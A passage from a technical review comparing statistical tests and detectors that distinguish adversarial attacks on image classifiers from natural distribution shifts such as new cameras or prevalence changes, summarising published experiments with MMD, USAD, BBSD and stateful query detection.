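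The theorem can be partly extended to batch tests by treating the whole window as a single input, because it holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, such as the largest change to any image in the window. Suppose someone claimed that a batch test on CIFAR-10 flags every window in which the classifier gets more than 10% of the images wrong, for alterations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The same two steps, now searching over whole windows, would give a method that labels at least 90% of the images correctly under any alteration of up to 4/255. The best robust classifier that Tramèr cites reached about 79%, so this claim would deserve the same scepticism as those about the 12 detectors.

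If the claim covered only windows with more than 25% errors, it would imply 75% robust accuracy, which is within reach of known methods. The reduction therefore doesn't rule out batch tests that catch heavy attacks, but it is a reason to doubt any promise to catch every light attack.

Zhou and colleagues prove that their test respects α and that its power grows with sample size against adversarial examples that change the spread or local stability of the features. Their theorems give no worst-case guarantee, so Tramèr's result does not contradict them. But a batch test's measured power can mislead in the way Tramèr describes if researchers measure it on a fixed set of attacks and then expect it to hold against an attacker who knows about the test.

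## Experiments that run the same tests on natural and adversarial changes

Researchers have to measure the power of a particular test against a particular camera or attack, because no theorem gives it. They alter clean images in a known way, run the test many times and count the alarms. In the experiments below, the attackers ignore the monitor.

### Ten simulated shifts

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They trained one ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on 50,000 MNIST digits and another on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They randomly split the remaining images from each dataset into 10,000 for reference and 10,000 for testing, and altered only the test images. They then ran each statistical test on between 10 and 10,000 test images at a significance level of α = 0.05. They repeated this with five random splits.

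The adversarial examples came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. The other shifts imitated changes that happen without an attacker. Some added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, presumably on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Others rotated, moved and enlarged the images, and the medium version used rotations of 40 degrees and displacements and zooms of 20%. Another removed images of one class, and two combined a change in the classes with the medium transformations.

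These are the detection rates for BBSD, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each softmax output and a Bonferroni correction:

| Simulated shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Large noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small transformations | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Medium transformations | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
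| Large transformations | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| One class thinned out or removed | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Medium transformations, one class thinned out or removed | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium transformations, only one class left | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The attack's detection rates fall in the middle of the table. It is harder to detect than a medium rotation and much easier to detect than mild noise, so its rates alone would not identify it as adversarial.

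Each adversarial detection rate pools only 30 runs, from two datasets, three fractions of altered images and five splits, so the rates are less precise than their two decimal places imply. With 100 images, the test therefore detected the attack in 13 runs and the medium transformations in 20. With 1,000 images, the counts were 25 and 27, a negligible difference. Even with 10,000 images, the test flagged small noise in 3 of 30 runs, hardly more than a 5% false-alarm rate would produce.

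Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Averaged over the shifts, the same test had these detection rates:

| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Altering a tenth of 1,000 images was about as easy to detect as altering half of 100. Under the 1/η² rule, reducing the altered fraction from half to a tenth should require 25 times as many images, but here it took only 10 times as many. However, these results are averages over shifts that almost any test detects and shifts that almost none does, so they are a poor check on the rule. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that detectors for single images might work better when only 10% of the images are altered.

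Detection rates depended heavily on what was tested. Averaged over all shifts, softmax outputs gave a detection rate of 0.47 at 100 images, compared with 0.36 for raw pixels, 0.22 for predicted classes with a chi-squared test and 0.21 for the domain classifier. At 1,000 images, the domain classifier reached 0.51 and softmax outputs reached 0.70. Against the attack, MMD on autoencoder features had a detection rate of only 0.40 at 1,000 images, less than half that of BBSD. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, by researchers at the online retailer Trendyol, repeated some of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD tests in 2026, but not BBSD. Its detection rates differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average.

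BBSD has an advantage against FGSM because FGSM is designed to change the outputs that BBSD compares. But FGSM is a one-step attack, much weaker than the worst-case attacks against which Rabanser and colleagues offered no defence. They also don't report the ε they used for FGSM, though detection depends heavily on it.

Another of their experiments shows that a detected shift need not reduce accuracy. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects, each taken from all around. The researchers used views from 0 to 175 degrees as the reference and views from 180 to 355 degrees as the new data. The tests correctly detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before, so an operator would have gained nothing by taking it offline. When the researchers shuffled the angles at random between the two sets, the tests detected nothing.

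### Blurred digits and attacked digits

In 2017, Grosse and colleagues compared attacks to harmless-looking changes, using distances instead of alarm rates. They altered MNIST digits in several ways and used MMD and the energy distance to measure how far sets of 1,000 altered digits lay from the training images. The energy distance is related to MMD but uses plain distances between images instead of a kernel.

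| Change to the digits | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 130.85 |
| Attack on a decision tree (about 1 pixel) | 0.100 | 130.71 |
| Saliency-map attack (about 20 pixels) | 0.140 | 137.63 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.90 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.00 |
| Attack on a linear classifier, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.32 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 213.97 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 | 128.52 |
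| Subsampling | 2.159 | 102.70 |

The saliency-map attack alters only the few pixels that most affect the classifier's prediction. Subsampling keeps only some of the original pixel values.

Blurred digits are further from the training digits in MMD than digits altered by any of the attacks, and subsampled digits are further still. No MMD threshold could separate the attacks from the harmless changes. A threshold low enough to flag the weaker FGSM attack (0.281) would also flag mirrored digits (0.306), and any threshold high enough to avoid flagging unmodified digits would miss the attack on the decision tree.

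Grosse and colleagues write that blur significantly increases only the energy distance, but in their table blur raises MMD almost tenfold and slightly lowers the energy distance. The table is the better guide because it contains the measurements.

The energy distance ranks the changes quite differently, with the attacks highest and blur and subsampling below unmodified digits. A monitor might therefore be able to tell attacks from natural changes by computing both distances, but the evidence is limited to raw pixels from one collection of white digits on black backgrounds, with a handful of settings. The blur is also not clearly harmless, since Grosse and colleagues chose it because an earlier attack's adversarial examples look blurred too.

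They then ran MMD as a proper test, with a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 bootstrap samples to set the threshold and α = 0.05. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test rejected equality in all 200 repetitions, which is a strict standard. On MNIST, with every image in the window adversarial, they needed:

- 10 images for the attack on a linear classifier
- 50 images for FGSM at ε = 0.275
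- 100 images for the saliency-map attack

Even 500 images were not enough for the test to detect the attack on the decision tree. On unmodified digits, the test found no significant difference about 95% of the time, as it should.

Sorting the digits by their original, correct class before testing reduced the number of images needed to detect the saliency-map attack to 50 and made the decision-tree attack detectable with 50. But an operator doesn't know the correct class. When the researchers sorted by the class that the model predicted, they still needed 100 images to detect the saliency-map attack and again failed to detect the decision-tree attack.

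### Whether MMD detects adversarial images at all

Carlini and Wagner challenged the good results on digits in the same year, reporting that the MMD test failed to tell adversarial images from natural ones. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and perturbation budgets from 6/255 to 20/255, and the test failed again.

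Grosse's result and this one can both be right. If MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.275 is about 70/255, almost nine times the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10. Noise of that size also stands out more against a black background than against grass or fur.

Gao and colleagues concluded that natural and adversarial images do come from different distributions, but that earlier researchers had used MMD badly. Their paper corrects three problems with that earlier use.

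**A learned kernel.** A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats all pixel differences alike. Two photographs of different dogs differ far more in their pixels than a photograph and its altered copy, so the ordinary variety of images drowns out the perturbation. Inside the classifier the proportions change, because the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect there. Gao and colleagues measured MMD at five depths of a ResNet-18 and found the largest gap between natural and adversarial images in the second-to-last layer. Their kernel combines the features from that layer with the images themselves:

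k(x, y) = [(1 − w) · s(x, y) + w] · q(x, y)

Here s is a Gaussian similarity between the features, q is a Gaussian similarity between the images, and w is a number between 0 and 1. With the factor q and a positive w, MMD is still zero only if the two distributions are equal. The resulting test is called SAMMD, for semantic-aware MMD.

**Maximised power.** The kernel has settings, namely w and the widths of the two Gaussians, and poor settings can ruin the test. For large samples of size n, power depends mainly on

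√n · MMD² / σ

where σ describes how much the estimate of MMD² varies when the distributions differ. Gao and colleagues therefore choose the settings that maximise MMD² / σ. They do this on one part of the images and run the test on the rest, since a kernel tuned and tested on the same images would find differences in pure noise. The cost is that fewer images remain for the test itself.

**A bootstrap for dependent data.** The usual permutation test assumes that the images in a set are independent. This assumption fails when an attacker makes several adversarial examples from one photograph or attacks images on which the classifier was trained. Gao and colleagues measured somewhat more dependence in such sets than in natural images, about 13% more on their score at the largest ε. When they ran the permutation test on these dependent data, its false-alarm rate rose above 5%.

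Their remedy, the wild bootstrap, keeps the images in order and multiplies their contributions to the statistic by random numbers. Each random number is partly inherited from the one before:

W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · Z_t

where Z_t is fresh normal noise and l sets how slowly the inheritance fades. Neighbouring images get similar multipliers, so the simulated values of the statistic reflect the dependence between neighbours.

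Dependence among ordinary images, such as ten photographs of the same vase from one seller, is a bigger problem for a monitor than dependence among adversarial images, because a window full of adversarial images should raise an alarm anyway. Dependence among ordinary images was also a problem with the mammograms that Roschewitz and colleagues studied.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments with 500 images and ε = 8/255, SAMMD with all three repairs had higher power than the other tests against each of the six attacks. The features seem to account for most of this advantage, since SAMMD still did better when the researchers gave the wild bootstrap to tuned kernels on raw pixels and to kernels that learned their own features. SAMMD also worked when the attacker had targeted a ResNet-34 and the monitor took its features from a ResNet-18, or the reverse.

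The dispute therefore arose because people meant different versions of the test. Carlini and Wagner were right about MMD with a fixed Gaussian kernel on pixels, and an operator who installs a ready-made MMD test without choosing the features should expect the same result.

### Windows of 10 to 50 images

SAMMD still needed fairly large windows. Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce them with USAD, which compares the spread of the features and their stability under random noise instead of their average. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point near the image and takes several small steps, here five. With ε = 4/255, α = 0.05 and 1,000 repetitions, the power was:

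| Test | 10 images | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL are newer versions of MMD that combine several kernels. With 30 or 40 images, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL detect the attack almost every time, but MMDAgg does not. These results show that MMD can detect adversarial images. USAD's advantage is largest at 10 images, where the best MMD test misses the attack in a quarter of the windows.

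The conditions were favourable because every image in these windows was adversarial, and Zhou and colleagues kept only adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier. They also restricted the three combined tests to two kernels each, to match the two statistics in USAD, but the combined tests might do better with more kernels.

Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. With 50 images and ε = 1/255, USAD's power across five attacks ranged from 0.219 to 0.810 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.135 to 0.748 on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, its power was at least 0.966 on both datasets.

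Of the attacks tested, USAD detected FGSM best on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255 and worst on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, the variance discrepancy alone detected FGSM in only 51.6% of windows, though it had detected PGD on CIFAR-10 every time. Its companion statistic, which measures stability under noise, detected the same ImageNet attack in 93.1% of windows. An operator can't assume that a statistic that does well on one dataset will do well on another, or that the same attacks will be hardest to detect.

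### A shared score for single images

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee and colleagues proposed one score for detecting both unfamiliar and adversarial images, computed for each image separately. The score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a centre while accounting for how much the features normally vary and how they vary together.

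At each layer of the network, the method finds the class centre nearest to the image's features. It then changes the image slightly to bring its features closer to that centre, and uses the negative of the remaining distance as that layer's score, so familiar images score higher. Logistic regression supplies the weights for combining the layers' scores into one.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a simpler version that ignores the classes and measures distance from the features of all the images. It was as effective as the original on unfamiliar images and on four attacks. A detector trained only on FGSM also worked on the other attacks. The researchers took this as support for their hypothesis that the score does not depend on how confidently the network classifies an image. Such a score reacts to unusual features in general, so it is hard to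 identify the cause from it, as it is with a batch test.

A score that works on single images may not give a valid batch test. Gao and colleagues tried MMD on Mahalanobis features, and its false-alarm rate on natural images was far above 5%. They attribute this to the features being sensitive to any perturbation. That can't be the whole explanation, because a correct threshold accounts for this sensitivity as long as the test treats both sets of images alike. The problem may be how the features were fitted. An operator should measure the false-alarm rate on clean windows before trusting such a combination.

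### Weak attacks on larger photographs

In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) compared batch tests on ImageNet, with FGSM and PGD among the shifts. They used 49,000 validation images as the reference and altered the other 1,000, repeating this over 15 random splits. They report the AUROC, the probability that a shifted window gets a higher score than an unshifted one, rather than power at a fixed α. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

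For a ResNet50 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on softmax outputs, the attack and a mild change of zoom come out almost level:

| Shift | Accuracy lost | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.0001 | 5.2 points | 64% | 72% | 80% | 100% |
| Zooming out to 90% | 1.8 points | 61% | 71% | 91% | 100% |

The attack reduced accuracy almost three times as much as the natural change did, but with windows of 50 or 100 images, the test distinguished both from unshifted windows about equally well. With 200 images, it detected the natural change better. The size of the test's signal is therefore a poor indicator of how much accuracy has fallen.

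MMD on softmax outputs barely beat chance on either shift. With 1,000 images, its AUROC was 55% for the attack and 53% for the zoom. This again suggests that using the classifier's outputs doesn't guarantee detection without a suitable test, though the researchers limited MMD to 1,000 reference images because of its computational demands.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own method uses the reference set to learn ten thresholds for the classifier's confidence and the share of ordinary images that should exceed each one. It raises an alarm when too few images in a window exceed the thresholds. With windows of 50 images, its AUROC was 88% for FGSM and 81% for the zoom, well above the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's. It is also faster, because it stores only the thresholds and expected shares instead of the reference images. In a simulated run with a million reference images, it took less than a thousandth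 of a second to reach a decision, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test took 95 seconds.

But the method counts only shortfalls in confidence. An attacker who makes the classifier confidently wrong, as FGSM can, might leave the shares intact or raise them. The good result on FGSM is probably partly due to the weakness of the attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.0001 is about one-fortieth of a colour step, so saving the photograph in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the perturbation. An attacker would have to feed the altered numbers directly into the network, which a seller uploading photographs to the marketplace can't do.

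Small differences are also unreliable because there were only 15 splits. Their method's AUROC for the zoom fell from 81% to 72% when the window doubled from 50 to 100 images, even though more data should not make detection worse.

### How much depends on the chosen strength

The ranking of attacks and natural changes depends on settings the experimenter picks. Rabanser and colleagues' noise went from almost undetectable to easy to detect as its standard deviation rose from 1 to 100, and a different ε would have moved their attack up or down the table as well. Grosse and colleagues' stronger FGSM attack used an ε 2,750 times that of the ImageNet attack in the table above. Saying that a test detects FGSM therefore means little without ε, the window size and the dataset. It would be fairer to match changes by how much they reduce accuracy than by labels such as "medium", but the published comparisons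 rarely do this.

The simulated streams are also simpler than real ones. An experimenter usually applies one change, or a planned pair, to images drawn at random. In the marketplace, sellers would switch to the new phone gradually, perhaps while toy sales rose for Christmas and some sellers were altering weapon photographs. A monitor that detects each change separately could react more strongly to the mixture, or more weakly if the changes' effects on its statistic partly cancel.

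These experiments are still useful because the researchers control the images. They know which images changed and have the correct labels, so they can measure false alarms, power and lost accuracy separately. They can also refute a general claim with a single counterexample. For example, blurred digits that have a larger MMD than attacked ones show that a large MMD does not always mean an attack, however artificial the blur is.

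They cannot measure what fraction of real alarms come from attacks, because they set the frequency of each cause themselves.

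## Signals that help to tell an attack from a natural change

When a window fails a two-sample test, the operator can measure how the images' features are spread, see which of several tests raised the alarm, ask someone to label a few of the images, or look up which accounts sent them. Each of these signals can make an attack a more or less likely explanation, but each has exceptions, and much of the evidence comes from small experiments.

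### Feature spread and local stability

Zhou and colleagues based USAD's two statistics on two effects they expect an attack to have on the classifier's features. First, a perturbation moves an image's features away from where clean features normally lie, which can make the features in a window more or less spread out than usual. Second, it tends to leave the image close to a decision boundary, the border between two of the classifier's possible answers. A little random noise should therefore change the features of an attacked image more than those of a clean one.

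The variance discrepancy, or VD, measures the spread. Let f(x) be the features of image x from the penultimate layer, and let ℓ be a Gaussian kernel on these features, equal to 1 when two lists are identical. The spread of a set of images is

V = 1 − average ℓ(f(x), f(x′))

where the average runs over all pairs of different images in the set. V is close to 0 for tightly packed features and rises towards 1 as they spread out. The statistic is the squared difference between the reference set and the window:

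VD = (V_ref − V_new)²

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, or PCD, measures local stability:

1. Make K copies of each image and add fresh Gaussian noise δₖ to each copy.
2. Compute the features of every copy and their average f̄, then summarise how they vary in a covariance matrix: S_x = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (f(x + δₖ) − f̄)(f(x + δₖ) − f̄)ᵀ
3. Compare the matrices of the reference images x with those of the window images y in the same way as MMD compares images, using a kernel ρ for matrices: PCD = average ρ(S_x, S_x′) + average ρ(S_y, S_y′) − 2 × average ρ(S_x, S_y)

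A permutation test sets the thresholds for both statistics. PCD takes much more computation than the other. Zhou and colleagues used 200 copies of each image (K = 200), so a window of 50 images takes 10,000 passes through the classifier. They found that 100 copies per image worked about as well, but 50 copies did not.

On a simple two-dimensional classifier, VD responded to the spread of the points in a window, and PCD responded to their distance from the decision boundary. Increasing the spread from 0.05 to 0.40 at a constant distance raised VD from 0.0035 to 0.2178 and left PCD at zero. Reducing the distance from 0.50 to 0.02 at a constant spread raised PCD from zero to 1.64 and left VD at about 0.003. Real attacks on CIFAR-10 followed a similar pattern. At ε = 1/255, FGSM changed the spread three times as much as AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. VD detected FGSM in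 79% of windows and AutoAttack in 26%.

Zhou and colleagues also directly compared an attack with a benign shift. The benign windows came from CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of photographs of the same ten classes. The attacked windows contained CIFAR-10 photographs altered with PGD at ε = 4/255. The researchers tested 100 windows of 50 images against each of 30 reference sets of 100 images.

| Statistic | Benign windows flagged | Attacked windows flagged | AUROC, benign against attacked |
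|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 7.77% | 100% | 0.9996 |
| VD | 9.75% | 100% | 1.0000 |

The size of the statistic separated attacks from natural changes almost perfectly, although some benign windows raised an alarm. It may therefore be better to set the threshold using known benign shifts instead of unchanged data.

However, the benign shift was mild. At α = 0.05, about 5% of unchanged windows would raise an alarm, and CIFAR-10.1 increased that to only 8–10%. The high AUROC may therefore add little to the earlier experiments, which had already shown that the statistics separate attacked images from clean ones. It would be harder to tell an attack from a benign shift that raised an alarm in most windows, as a new camera might. The researchers also tested only one attack, at one strength, from an attacker who did not try to evade the monitor, and they don't report this comparison for the two statistics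 combined. They also don't give the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, so "benign" here means only that nobody had attacked the images.

A change in the class mix can affect VD without any attack. Suppose ℓ is 1 for two images of the same class and 0 for images of different classes. V is then the probability that two randomly chosen images belong to different classes. With ten equally common classes, V is 0.90. If toys rise to half of the marketplace's photographs before Christmas and the other classes share the rest equally, V falls to 0.72. This 0.18 drop is larger than the 0.14 change that Zhou and colleagues measured for FGSM at ε = 1/255, though the comparison is rough because real features don't separate classes this cleanly. The operator could compute V separately for each predicted class, but an attack also changes which class the model predicts for some images.

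Noisy photographs could have a similar effect on PCD. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same phenomenon. If they are right, grainy photographs taken in poor light may lie about as close to a decision boundary as attacked ones.

Ambiguous photographs are another exception. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) filters an image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Some of its false positives were unaltered images that were hard to classify. For one unaltered image in the paper, the classifier's top two answers were lemon (10.85%) and jackfruit (9.43%). A small change might well reverse that order.

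Other detectors designed for attacks have the same difficulty with natural changes. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) describes detectors that flagged almost all the images in Corrupted MNIST, a set of distorted digits that people can still read but classifiers often can't. The researchers reasonably counted this as a success, because an operator would want to know about those images. But the operator could not have told from the alarm whether there had been an attack.

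PCD can also miss attacks that leave an image far from the boundary. In Zhou and colleagues' measurements at ε = 1/255, AutoAttack's images were further from the boundary than FGSM's, and PCD detected AutoAttack in only 22% of windows.

### Training a detector on both causes

A developer can also train a network to separate the causes. Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning the Chaos*, did this for classifiers that label photographs of faces as male or female. They used five versions of each training photograph: the original, two attacked versions and two with random noise. They trained the network to place each version near its own centre in feature space and away from the others, using MMD to measure distance. They then added layers that classify individual images as original, attacked or noisy.

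On 19,962 test photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the detector correctly sorted 99.5% of the originals, at least 99.5% of the images from each attack and 91.3% of those with Gaussian noise. For changes that were not in its training data, it correctly sorted over 99.9% of the images from three other attacks and 94.3% of those with speckle noise. However, these three attacks were closely related to the ones used in training. On a smaller collection of faces, a version trained on the FGSM and DeepFool attacks correctly sorted only 84.2% of the images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was not in its training data. This version also missorted about 8% of the originals, or about 80 photographs in a clean window of 1,000.

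The experiments show that a network can distinguish these attacks from random noise, but a new phone camera changes colour, sharpness and texture as well as adding noise. The detector would have to assign the camera's photographs to one of its only three classes, original, attacked or noisy, and the results give little indication of which it would be.

### Comparing alarms from different representations

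Because attacks are designed to change the classifier's output, a test on softmax outputs might respond more strongly to attacks, and a test on general image features more strongly to cameras. The data of Rabanser and colleagues partly fit this idea. The table compares their Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on softmax outputs with MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder, whose encoder has random weights:

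| Simulated shift | Softmax, 1,000 images | Autoencoder, 1,000 images | Softmax, 100 images | Autoencoder, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Large noise | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Medium transformations | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Medium transformations, one class thinned out or removed | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

With 1,000 images, the softmax test was better at detecting the attack, and the autoencoder test was better at detecting large noise. An operator might infer from these results that an alarm from the softmax test alone suggests an attack, but Rabanser and colleagues did not propose or test this diagnosis.

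The inference is also shaky because the two columns differ in both the representation and the statistical test. Averaged over all shifts at 1,000 images, softmax outputs had a higher detection rate than autoencoder features with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests (0.70 versus 0.56) but a lower one with MMD (0.50 versus 0.61). A fair comparison would run the same test on both representations, separately for each shift.

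The contrast also depends on the window size. With windows of 100 images, the gap between the two detection rates was 0.16 for the attack and 0.27 for the medium transformations, so the natural change fitted the supposed pattern of an attack better than the attack did.

Even with 1,000 images, a window produces only two yes-or-no results. If the tests' errors were independent, an output alarm without a feature alarm would occur in about 50% of attacked windows (0.83 × 0.60) and 27% of transformed ones (0.90 × 0.30). Tests on the same images are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are rough, but they suggest this pattern alone is weak evidence of an attack.

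Changes in prevalence are another exception, because they too show up mainly in the outputs. In the experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, feature tests detected on average fewer than half of the prevalence shifts across the datasets. With 250 mammography examinations, the output test detected only 25% of scanner changes, while all the feature tests except one with a random encoder detected at least 80%. A feature alarm without an output alarm is therefore a reasonable sign of new equipment. An output alarm without a feature alarm could come from an attack, but also from a change in prevalence, such as the rise in toys at Christmas.

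### Separating prevalence shift from covariate shift

Roschewitz and colleagues turned the difference between outputs and features into a full procedure for identifying shifts. For a classifier with C classes, it works as follows:

1. Run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the C outputs and an MMD test on features from a separate network that learned without labels. Apply the Bonferroni correction to all C + 1 p-values, and stop if none is significant.
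2. Estimate the class proportions in the window from the classifier's outputs. The method searches for one weight per class such that, after reweighting, the classifier's probabilities average out to the known proportions in the reference set. The weights then give the new proportions.
3. Resample the reference set so that its classes have these estimated proportions.
4. Compare the features of the window with those of the adjusted reference set. If they no longer differ significantly, conclude that the cause was a prevalence shift.
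5. If the features still differ, there is a covariate shift. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the adjustment but don't now, conclude that both kinds of shift are present. Otherwise, conclude that there is only a covariate shift.

Tests of the procedure used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with 200 random samples for each setting. The procedure correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average with 500 images, and 95% with 1,000. For changes of scanner, the average was 89% with 500 images or, in mammography, 250 examinations. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, with an average of 85% at 1,000 images and 77% for combined scanner and prevalence changes in one X-ray collection.

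None of these experiments included an attack, and the procedure has no outcome that indicates one. An attack that moves predictions towards one class could distort the estimate in step 2, which assumes that images within each class look as before. In the earlier two-class example, sellers altered half of the weapon photographs and the estimated share of weapons fell from 20% to about 9%. A different estimator with the same assumption could be wrong in a similar way. Step 3 would then build a reference set with about 9% weapons, although 20% of the photographs in the window still show weapons.

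The result would depend on how sensitive the feature test is. With a small window, the test may find no significant difference in step 4. The procedure would then report a prevalence shift, and the operator would conclude that fewer people were selling weapons. With a larger window, the test may detect the surplus of weapons that the adjustment created. The outputs now match, so the procedure would report a mixed shift. This is only partly right, because an attack is a covariate shift but prevalence has not changed.

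An operator could check for this mistake by measuring the distance between the reference set's features and the window's, before and after the adjustment. If weapons really had become rarer, the adjustment would bring the reference set closer to the window. Here it would move it further away. This follows from how the procedure works, but the experiments did not test it. The check also would not distinguish attacks from natural changes, because a new camera that makes guns look like toys could bias the estimate in the same way. Roschewitz and colleagues note that a change in image characteristics can affect outputs much as a change in prevalence does.

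### Labelling the most unusual images

Unlike the signals described so far, labels show directly whether the classifier is making more mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues describe a method that needs only a few labels. The operator has a person label the images in the window that the domain classifier ranks highest. If the deployed classifier gets too many of these images wrong, the shift is probably harmful.

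They found that the number of labels could be 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the total sample and still give a good approximation of accuracy. For 10,000 images, that means 10 to 100 labels. They also tried to find the images whose removal would most increase the p-value of the other tests, but got unremarkable results.

Labelling the top-ranked images mainly shows how the classifier performs on the images that changed most. If a tenth of the window has changed, the classifier could be wrong on every labelled image and still be right on 90% of the window. An operator who needs the overall accuracy should also label some images chosen at random.

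The procedure was meant to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, but the classifier's mistakes may also help to identify the cause. Sethi and Kantardzic observed that adversarial drift affects only the malicious class. Sellers gain only when weapons pass as toys, not when toys are mistaken for weapons. An attack is therefore more likely if most of the misclassified photographs clearly show weapons to a person but the classifier labels them as toys. Mistakes across many classes, on photographs with the same odd colours, would fit a new camera better.

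A camera can also cause mistakes in one direction. If it smooths the texture of metal until guns look like plastic, the image classifier may classify them as toys even though nobody has attacked it. And a natural change can hide a smaller attack. Suppose 30% of this week's photographs come from the new phone and sellers have altered 1%. The domain classifier will mostly learn to recognise the phone, so it may rank altered photographs from older phones too low for anyone to label them.

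### Near-duplicate queries

Attackers who cannot see inside a classifier often have to search for a perturbation by repeatedly submitting an image, checking the answer and changing the image slightly. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a successful attack of this kind usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries. Many of these queries are near-duplicates, which users whose images have changed because they bought a new phone have no reason to submit.

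The method in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) detects attacks by looking for similar images among each user's recent queries. A neural network converts every image into a short list of numbers, and images that look alike get similar lists. The method flags a new query if its list is, on average, too close to those of the user's earlier queries. The researchers set the threshold so that the method would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order.

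An attacker with several accounts can spread the queries among them, so *Blacklight* (2020) describes a system that searches the whole stream of queries. The system reduces each image to a set of short codes, called fingerprints. Near-identical images have mostly the same fingerprints. Looking up matching fingerprints is much faster than comparing each new image with millions of stored ones.

Ordinary images can also be near-duplicates, however. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested this with sequences of 50 images, 100 sequences of each kind. Their own method first looks for similar images and then checks how the classifier's outputs change over time. The table gives the number of sequences flagged by Blacklight, which uses similarity alone, and by their method:

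| Sequence | Similarity alone, CIFAR-10 | Similarity alone, ImageNet | Similarity and outputs, CIFAR-10 | Similarity and outputs, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of one image with random noise | 97 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive stills from a camera | 100 | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Similarity alone could not distinguish an attack from images taken by a fixed camera. When tuned for overall accuracy, Blacklight flagged none of the harmless sequences but detected only 53 of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

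The second check works because an attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. The method takes the class that the classifier chose for the first image and follows the probability of that class through the sequence. It then runs the Ljung-Box test, which measures whether values in a sequence depend on earlier ones. In its standard form, the statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

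where n is the number of queries and rₖ is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart. The method requires at least 15 similar queries and flags a sequence if the p-value is below 0.025. The researchers expect the outputs for ordinary camera stills to vary without such a pattern.

That expectation may not hold if the scene changes gradually. At dusk, a camera's pictures get steadily darker, and the classifier's probabilities may drift with them. A seller who walks around a vase while taking 20 photographs could produce a similar drift. The method raised no false alarms in 100 sequences of stills, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and it might be higher with other cameras. In a longer stream that mixed attacks, stills and unrelated images, the method's average false-positive rate on ImageNet was 0.06, compared with 0.42 for Blacklight at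 its default settings.

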